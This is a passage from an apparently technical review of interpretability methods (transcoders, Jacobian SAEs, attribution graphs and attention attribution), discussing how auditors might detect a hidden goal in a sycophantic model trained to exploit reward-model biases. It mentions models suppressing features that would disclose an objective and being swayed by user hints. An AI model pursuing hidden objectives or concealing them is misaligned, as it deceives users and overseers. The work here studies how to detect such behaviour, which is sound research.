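The skip transcoder did better on both measures in every model. On Pythia 160M, the researchers also tested an ordinary transcoder. Its labels were nearly as accurate, at 78.7 per cent, but it increased the loss by 1.23 per cent, slightly more than the SAE did. The improvement in predictions on that model came from the skip connection, which has no features to interpret. Transcoders were about as prone to feature absorption as SAEs.

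Good labels are weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own. For a more direct test, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model that writes simple children's stories and whose real features they knew. In each MLP layer, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons can affect the output, which forces neurons to specialise. Labels for these neurons predicted their activity with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

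They trained an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, to produce the middle layer's output. For every real neuron, they then found the learned feature with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower normalised error, at 0.01 compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

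This result is surprising because the SAE has the easier task of rebuilding a vector that it receives. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can rebuild outputs from convenient directions that the layer doesn't use, while a transcoder also has to match how each output depends on the input. Their transcoder had exactly the same form as the layer, which might have given it an unfair advantage, but it also scored higher when they changed the number of active features or how they were chosen. With 4 active features, for example, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378.

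The transcoder's score is less impressive in absolute terms, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Many of the transcoder's features must have pointed in noticeably different directions from the neurons they matched, even though it predicted the layer's output almost perfectly and could have copied the layer exactly.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs in FLUX.1, an image generator that processes text and image data in separate streams in its early blocks. For each stream in three blocks, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs at different sparsity levels, changing only the training objective between the two types. In all six settings, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or modestly more accurate. Together, these studies suggest that transcoders model the computation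 with little loss of accuracy or readability compared with SAEs, though Gemma Scope's result shows that this depends on how researchers train and test the two.

### Making the connections sparse

A transcoder has few active features, but the vectors that enter and leave it are as hard to read as before. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, take a different approach. They train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and keep the real layer between them. They then measure how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. These slopes form a matrix J, called the Jacobian, and the loss penalises their absolute sizes:

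L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × (sum of all |Jᵢⱼ|)

Here k is the number of active features in each SAE. With k = 32, at most 1,024 slopes per token can be nonzero. The penalty pushes the SAEs toward features for which each output feature depends on only a few input features.

In Pythia models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes and made reconstruction only slightly worse, and labels were about as accurate as for ordinary SAEs. A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also lowered input features by 1, a large change given that their median activation was 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of pairs of input and output features, the slope almost exactly predicted how much the output feature changed. In models with random weights, the connections were much less sparse than in trained models, and the penalty helped less. So the method seems to detect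 something that models learn, which high label scores don't guarantee.

Farnik and colleagues argue that comparing Jacobian SAEs with transcoders numerically wouldn't be meaningful, because the two methods are used to answer different questions. A transcoder feature shows that the layer performs some computation related to a concept, while a pair of Jacobian SAEs shows which input concepts the layer used to compute an output concept. In the padding model, the pair could connect "raters like long answers" to "keep writing", with a slope of 1.

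This is closer to what someone looking for a goal wants to know, and it uses the real layer rather than an imitation that could work differently. But the slopes can change from prompt to prompt, and the method has so far covered only one MLP layer at a time. The penalty may also favour features that make the connections look simpler than they are.

### The right output by the wrong route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed in moving from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's list of concepts can be useful even if the model divides up its activations differently. But a transcoder is meant to describe how the layer works, and it can predict every output in its training data while computing them differently from the layer. It may then predict wrongly on unfamiliar inputs, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

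Olah demonstrates the problem with a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution. Olah then makes one particular input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 per cent of the training data. The layer treats it like any other input, but the transcoder learns a special feature that is active on it and produces the whole output by itself. The transcoder learns this feature because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than the three that the correct solution needs for this input. As a result, the first output appears to depend on the first three inputs, although in the real layer it depends only on the first.

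Something similar might happen in an audit if a transcoder's training data contained many copies of one test scenario. The transcoder might learn a single feature that leads from the scenario to the model's usual response. A researcher would then see one direct step, even if the model had combined several considerations.

To fix this, Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's slopes and the layer's. In the toy model, this removed the special feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the slopes exactly in real models. Under superposition, neurons that help represent one feature also help represent others, which adds many small slopes that a good explanation should ignore. A transcoder does have to predict the model's state after every layer, not just the final answer, which limits how far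 it can stray.

The problem also seems to affect real language models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of the features closely copied single neurons in both their input and output directions. In late layers, these neuron features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. For Gemma 3 4B, the paper compared the transcoder's slopes with the layer's on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

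The other features also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had about a million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In another test, they used only the layer's most active neurons, with a simple learned correction. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on those predictions.

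Given Olah's point about superposition, 0.3 shouldn't be read as the share of the computation that a transcoder gets right. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared slopes and did not test whether the transcoder predicts the effects of interventions. They also found cases where transcoders help. For instance, a transcoder for Gemma had features for red, while the model itself used three neurons that each also responded to other things. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while single neurons almost never were. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts.

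This matters for goals because a narrow concept such as "reward models like chocolate in recipes" probably doesn't have its own neuron, so its transcoder feature would belong to the less reliable group. The feature for a concept that is active in nearly every answer might be more reliable, since neuron features are active more than ten times as often as the others on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise researchers to focus on features that reappear when they retrain the transcoder and that match the layer's own computation. Faithfulness is even harder to ensure when one transcoder covers several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such a transcoder can match the model's behaviour while representing a chain of steps as a sum of single steps.

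## How an attribution graph traces an answer back through the model

A transcoder describes one layer, but an answer depends on all of them. To follow a concept from the prompt to the output, researchers need features for every MLP layer and a way to add up what each feature contributes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, developed at Anthropic mainly on a small 18-layer research model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

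### Replacing the MLP layers

The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but can add to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. For layer 3, the equations are

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3 and a₃ lists the activations of that layer's features. D₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1 features add at layer 3. JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

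The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter, because models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder used only features in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn. The cross-layer graph leaves out this exchange, so it is wrong if the model really works that way.

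The sparsity penalty encourages such simplifications. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output directions, and four directions of length 1 form a vector of length 2. A feature that writes to four layers this way therefore incurs at most half the total penalty of four equally active features that write to one layer each. In a preliminary check of two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not match the original computation, though a concept that several layers compute together could produce the same pattern.

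Replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction gives a replacement model. This model can run on its own, using the original attention layers, but small errors in early layers grow in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on prompts that the 18-layer model completes correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best one chose the same next token as the original half the time. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLP layers they had modelled in their image generator, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures and small objects.

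### Matching the model on one prompt

To explain a particular answer, researchers build a local replacement model for that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations. They then hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and add the difference y − ŷ to each reconstruction ŷ so that it matches the recorded MLP output y.

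The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original because the researchers have added whatever the features failed to reproduce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, since the corrections are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

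The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent the corrections. An error node can affect later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation, so anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop there.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

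Each contribution is an activation times a weight, as in the previous section. Here the weight covers every direct route between the two features, both within one token position and through attention heads to later positions. Routes that pass through another feature appear as separate steps. Because the contributions are added together, the graph divides each feature's score exactly among its sources.

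### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To find the important ones, researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. They ignore the signs of the contributions, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and compute

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A counts one-step paths, A² two-step paths, and so on.

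Suppose the output "Austin" gets 40 per cent of its input from Texas features, 40 per cent from features for naming a capital, 10 per cent directly from the word "Dallas" and 10 per cent from an error node. The Texas features get 75 per cent of their input from "Dallas" and 25 per cent from another error node, and the features for naming a capital depend only on the word "capital". The total influence of "Dallas" on the output is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.4, and that of the error nodes is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from "capital". The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes, which here is 0.8.

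By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one connection in 500, but that can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers therefore group features by hand into supernodes. For example, when the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one.

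The grouping depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods and found none sufficient. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique that reduces the manual work.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

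The graph contains both a two-step route and a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". In the two-step route, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of Texas features. Separately, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas group and the capital-naming group then jointly promote "Austin", partly through features for saying that word. In the direct route, the Dallas features connect directly to the features for saying "Austin".

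To test the graph, the researchers set each group of features in Haiku itself to −2 times its normal activation, one group at a time. The results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* broadly fit the graph. Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas group fell to zero, the capital-naming group stayed at 88 per cent of its normal level, and the model's top answers were two other state capitals, Albany and Sacramento. When they inhibited the capital-naming group, the top answer was "Texas". Inhibiting the "state" group made little difference, leaving "Austin" at 91 per cent.

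Inhibiting Dallas can't show which route contributes more to the answer, because both begin there. Inhibiting the Texas group is more informative. It reduced "Austin" to 6 per cent, which suggests that the two-step route contributes more than the shortcut. However, a negative activation pushes the model away from Texas as well as removing it, and that push might also outweigh the shortcut's contribution.

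The swap experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers found the features for California by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. They then inhibited Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated California in its place. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
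| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The second step evidently takes whatever place the first step supplies and combines it with the request for a capital. Places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit this mechanism less well.

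The intermediate step also seems to occur outside Haiku and to be detectable without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of question through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

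### What the connections add

A list of active features for this prompt would include Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin. That list would look the same if the model had memorised the answer and represented Texas without using it to get there. The graph also shows the order of the steps, which features influence which, and the separate routes that lead to the same answer.

Parallel routes are common. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, which is what adding 9 to 9 gives. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

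For the sycophantic model, a graph could show whether "chocolate" comes from ordinary knowledge of recipes, from what reward models score highly, or from both. The answer alone doesn't show which, because ordinary Haiku also adds chocolate to some recipes.

An attribution graph covers only one prompt and one output token. A graph for the word "chocolate" in a recipe doesn't explain the rest of the recipe. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) partly addresses this by combining the graphs for selected tokens into one for each sentence of a model's written reasoning. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given and shows only active features, although an inactive one may be crucial. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find out why it answered a question it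 should have declined, researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A model might likewise suppress the features that would lead it to disclose an objective, and an ordinary graph of its denial would leave those features out.

### How faithful the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are selected successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model does. Error nodes are often the reason a graph fails. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

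A graph can also be wrong where it looks complete, and the interventions test less than they appear to. Researchers change a feature, calculate the effect on the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed while the rest of the real model runs. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, because the calculation uses the same weights as the graph, so the real test is whether C also falls. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such indirect effects may not exist in the real model, and they put most trust in changes to its output. The researchers also tended to use the range of layers that produced the largest effect, which makes a successful result more likely.

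Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness more systematically. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores ranked these effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged considerably over further layers. Individual steps in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

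Newer transcoders leave less to the error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary ones, though the models and prompts differed from those in *CLT-Forge*. The replacement score measures only how much of the graph the features account for. A transcoder like Olah's, which reproduces every output through the wrong computation, would score perfectly.

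Different measures of quality don't always improve together. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote with colleagues from five organisations, describes fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

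Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that a graph is more reliable in the late layers than in the early ones. In the last third of the layers, features that copy single neurons made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. When they removed such features' contributions to addition, accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, so the model depended on what those features describe. In early layers, at most a third of the nodes copied single neurons, so the graph depends more on other, less reliable features there.

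Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings on small models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied the method to how GPT-2 recognises that one number is greater than another, which earlier researchers had already worked out by other means. The method found real structure, but there were hints that it divides up the mechanism differently.

### What one prompt can show about a standing goal

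In the joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The same limit applies to goals. A graph of the soup recipe might show that a representation of reward-model preferences raised the probability of "chocolate". The concept would then pass the test of use on this occasion. But the graph might look much the same if the user had asked for a recipe that reward models would like. The concept would then come from the user's request, and the model might not use it in the next conversation.

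A model may have the goal even if the concept doesn't appear in the graph. The concept might be part of an error node, act through attention, or disappear when the researchers simplify the graph. In their diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. They suggest that future work could exclude features active on every prompt in a family. That would make the graphs easier to read, but it could also remove the features for a goal that affects every answer.

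To show that the sycophantic model has a standing goal, researchers would need graphs for many unrelated requests, in which the same concept leads to chocolate in a recipe, a film title in a conversation and a closing verse in a poem. They would also need graphs for requests where no bias applies, and for the same requests given to the informed model. If they convinced the sycophantic model that reward models now disliked chocolate, the concept's contribution to "chocolate" should turn negative. Inhibiting the concept should weaken all the biased answers, including those the researchers had not graphed.

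The same concept may be hard to recognise from one graph to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features in larger transcoders were even more specific. A goal might be spread over different features in the same way. Researchers could group these features by hand, but someone who expects to find a goal may group whichever features fit that expectation.

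Researchers can instead compare the shapes of many graphs without interpreting every feature. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) compares graphs of individual steps in a model's reasoning to look for structural patterns that predict mistakes. A similar comparison might detect biased answers, but a pattern that predicts a bias is not necessarily the goal behind it.

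Researchers can also study the weights between features, which suit a standing goal because they stay fixed from one prompt to the next, as the goal must. This works well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues considered only the features active on two-digit sums and found general rules, such as connections from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" to features for numbers ending in 5. Outside such a narrow domain, researchers need a correction such as TWERA for features that are never active together, but it tends to discard the weights by which one feature keeps another inactive. The weights also connect features only within one token position, so they don't show how a goal that shapes a recipe draws on the user's request.

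## What attribution graphs leave out about attention

A goal that shapes a recipe has to draw on the user's request, and only the attention layers carry information from the request to the answer. An attribution graph shows what information those layers carried, but not why the model attended to one part of the request rather than another, because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed.

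Attribution graphs don't show why a model attends to particular parts of its input, and that can decide a question about its motives. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a hard maths problem and suggests an answer, and the model's written reasoning leads to that answer. Lindsey and colleagues could trace how the hint influenced the reasoning, but their graph could not show why the model attended to the hint. Perhaps the answer called for a number and the hint was the nearest one, or perhaps the model's answers depend on what users want to hear. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes trained on the residual stream can identify answers that a hint has swayed, even when the written reasoning doesn't reveal its influence. These probes detect the behaviour but don't explain what directed the model's attention.

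### Where a head attends and what it carries

Each attention head has two halves. The matrices behind its queries and keys form the QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern. The output and value matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head carries. If A(t, s) is the weight that position t gives to position s, and xₛ is the activation at s, the head adds this to the residual stream at t:

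A(t, 1)OVx₁ + A(t, 2)OVx₂ + … + A(t, t)OVxₜ

With the attention weights held constant, this is a weighted sum. Doubling a feature in x₁ doubles its contribution, and the contributions of different features add up. In the real model, the weights depend on the activations. Each attention score comes from multiplying something computed from xₜ by something computed from xₛ, and softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, makes each weight depend on the scores at all the positions. If the graph let the weights vary, one feature's influence would depend on many others, and the graph could no longer divide each feature's score exactly among its sources.

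Freezing the attention patterns makes the effects between features linear, but it removes the QK circuit from the graph. The graph also adds up the contributions of all the heads, so it doesn't show which heads made a connection. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that for many prompts these omissions made Anthropic's earlier graphs useless. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct connection from features on the first "Sally" to the output, from which we learn only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

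Later graphs often have the same gap. Mazur and colleagues also kept their image generator's attention patterns fixed and left explaining those patterns to future work, as a separate and harder problem.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with a method called QK attribution. Leaving out the division by the square root of the vectors' dimension, the attention score is the dot product of a query and a key:

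score(t, s) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xₛ) = xₜᵀMxₛ

Here M is the matrix W_QᵀW_K, which depends only on the trained weights. An SAE can express both activations as sums of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on:

xₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

xₛ = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

Putting these sums into the score and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

score(t, s) = a₁b₁(v₁ᵀMv₁) + a₁b₂(v₁ᵀMv₂) + a₂b₁(v₂ᵀMv₁) + …

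Each term is the product of a query-side feature's activation, a key-side feature's activation, and a factor that measures how well the head matches the two features. Both sums also include a constant vector and an error, which add further terms. All the terms together add up exactly to the score, and researchers can list them by size. In many models the factor also depends on where the tokens are in the text, because the model rotates queries and keys according to position.

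Suppose a user asks for a calculation involving the number 7 and says they got 4. Just before the answer, one head can attend to either number. At that position, a feature for "a number comes next" has activation 2 and a feature for "agree with the user" has activation 1. Both numbers have a "number" feature with activation 2, and the 4 also has a feature for "the user's own answer" with activation 3. The head's factor is 0.5 for the pair of features about numbers, 1 for the pair about the user, and zero for all other pairs.

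| Pair of features | Score for the 4 | Score for the 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "A number comes next" and "number" | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| "Agree with the user" and "the user's own answer" | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the 4 gets 95 per cent of the head's attention and the 7 gets 5 per cent. If the feature for agreeing with the user were inactive, both scores would be 2 and the head would split its attention equally between the 4 and the 7.

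In a graph with frozen attention, the 95 per cent would be fixed. The graph would connect the 4 to the answer, but it would not connect "agree with the user" to the answer through this head, because that feature affects only the attention score. If another model's head favoured the most recent number, it could have the same attention pattern on this prompt. The two models would then have the same graph, although only the first attended to the hint in order to agree.

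### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has too many heads for researchers to examine the feature pairs in all of them, so they need to know which heads carried a given connection in the graph. These heads are hard to identify with transcoders, because the two features may be several layers apart and the information can pass through a different head, or none, at every layer. With five layers of twelve heads between the features, there are 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes, not counting the choice of token positions.

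Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. A connection then passes through at most one attention layer. If the earlier feature has activation a and direction v, and the later one has activation b and direction w, the contribution of head h is

a × b × (wᵀOₕVₕv) × Aₕ(t, s)

They call this the head loading. If a is 2 and b is 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.1 contributes 0.18, while a head with a weight of 0.3 and a factor of 1 contributes 0.6. So the head with the highest attention weight doesn't always contribute the most. Once researchers know which heads have high loadings, they use QK attribution to explain why those heads attended where they did.

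The graphs that explain attention are thus built from SAE features. Transcoders were meant for studying computation and SAEs for studying representation, but here SAE features help to explain a computation that the transcoder graphs left out. The researchers had also tried features for the outputs of attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, connections through the MLP layers may apply only to the prompt at hand, which is the problem that led to transcoders.

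### Copying a name and choosing an answer

In the example about Aunt Sally, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. The feature pairs behind their scores suggest two overlapping rules, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles. The second rule relied on earlier heads, which attended from "Sally" to the title before it and recorded that the name follows "Aunt".

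Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They turned down the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the word "Sally", but only in the keys of those heads, so the heads could still carry the same information. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and wrote common names for aunts instead. This test is more informative than removing "Sally" altogether because it shows that the features affect the answer by directing attention.

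In a second case, Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). The older graph showed features for small leading to features for large, but not what reversed the meaning. QK attribution revealed features for "opposite" on the query side. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model became much less likely to write "grand" and began to offer near-synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

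Multiple-choice questions are closer to the problem of motives because the model has to choose between options. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The older graph had a direct connection from the letter B to the answer "B". The new method showed that a "correct answer" feature was active on option B. The heads matched this feature with features at the end of the prompt that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. It also matched the constant part of the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when nothing calls for one. The researchers then lowered the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported their account.

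A model that chose whichever option its user would like best might use the same heads with a different feature on the chosen option. A frozen graph would connect the letter B to the answer "B" in both cases, while QK attribution could distinguish them. But the researchers don't fully know how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" feature gets some of its input from features for the end of the war, and error nodes hide most of what comes from other tokens.

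### Heads that check whether statements agree

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, and then another about whether it is red. They expected the model to recall a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

The answer came from a feature for plausible properties of things in the graph for "yellow", and from a feature for discordant statements in the graph for "red". Both features got strong input from the word "banana", and the small differences between those inputs did not explain the opposite results. The inputs differed mainly in which attention heads carried them. The researchers call one set concordance heads and the other discordance heads. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the concordance heads, while the pair of "red" and "banana"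 lowers it. These effects are reversed in the discordance heads.

The comparison therefore happens in the QK circuits. Each set of heads attends to "banana" when its condition is met, and its OV circuit then writes the corresponding result. To test this, the researchers took the question about yellow and changed only the input to the queries, strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads was also enough to change the answer.

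Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single discordance head can be enough to reject it. The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 is 23. Again, there was no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first. It seems to have matched the difference between 18 and 23 to the 5 in the question.

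A model could check a possible answer against an objective in a similar way. If the sycophantic model did this, a QK circuit might match "chocolate" with what reward models like. A frozen graph would then show the result and its effect on the recipe, but not the comparison that produced it. Kamath and colleagues have not tested this, and they regard their account of the heads as preliminary. Their published cases also don't include the attention to the hint.

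### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains the score for one position, but how much a head attends to that position also depends on the scores of all the others. In the calculation example, the pair of features for numbers contributes 2 of the hint's 5 points, but it also contributes 2 points to the other number, so it does not affect how the head divides its attention between them. If the feature for "a number comes next" were inactive, the scores would be 3 and 0, and the hint would still get 95 per cent of the attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions of feature pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere.

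*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, a method that tests effects on the final attention weight. ACC++ splits the matrix M into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. Each candidate signal is what one earlier part of the model wrote along one of these directions. The method estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. In the example, removing the signal for "a number comes next" would not change the weight, while removing the signal for agreeing with the user would reduce it from 95 to 50 per cent.

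ACC++ traces are typically 2 to 10 times smaller than those of an earlier version, which used an approximation that ignored some of this competition. ACC++ works on the original model without a trained dictionary, so it also avoids error nodes. But its signals can be hard to interpret. Automatically written descriptions fitted better than chance for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

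Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Gemma 2 2B, an MLP layer writes a signal at the last word that causes an attention head to attend to "Dallas", and the head then carries "Austin" to the end of the prompt. ACC++ does not trace what caused the MLP layer to write that signal, so an auditor looking for the origin of a choice would still need something like a transcoder to trace that step.

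### What the dictionary misses

QK attribution misses whatever its SAE misses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) finds the relevant directions without a dictionary of features. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of fruits, animals and other things, followed by the name of a category. For heads that attend to the items in that category, they measured how queries align with the keys of those items and of the rest. Subtracting one average from the other leaves the part of the alignment that depends on the category.

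For each of five categories, that part consisted of a single direction. The researchers then swapped the components along these directions between, for example, a fruit and an animal. Only some of the head's attention moved from one to the other, so the head must also use something else.

They got a clearer result on prompts that list objects and the boxes they are in, then ask which box holds, say, the jam. Some heads find the right box partly by the word "jam" and partly by its place in the list. Changing either one moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The method can also show, word by word, how much of a score neither kind of information explains.

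Researchers have to decide which feature to look for before they can use this method, so it could not reveal an objective that nobody had thought of. It would suit an auditor who already suspects that a model attends to signs of what its user wants, since the auditor could write matched prompts with and without those signs.

### Work shared among many heads

The Aunt Sally experiment required changes to many heads, partly because heads compensate for one another. When the researchers held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. If several heads do one job together, explaining each head separately may not reveal that job.

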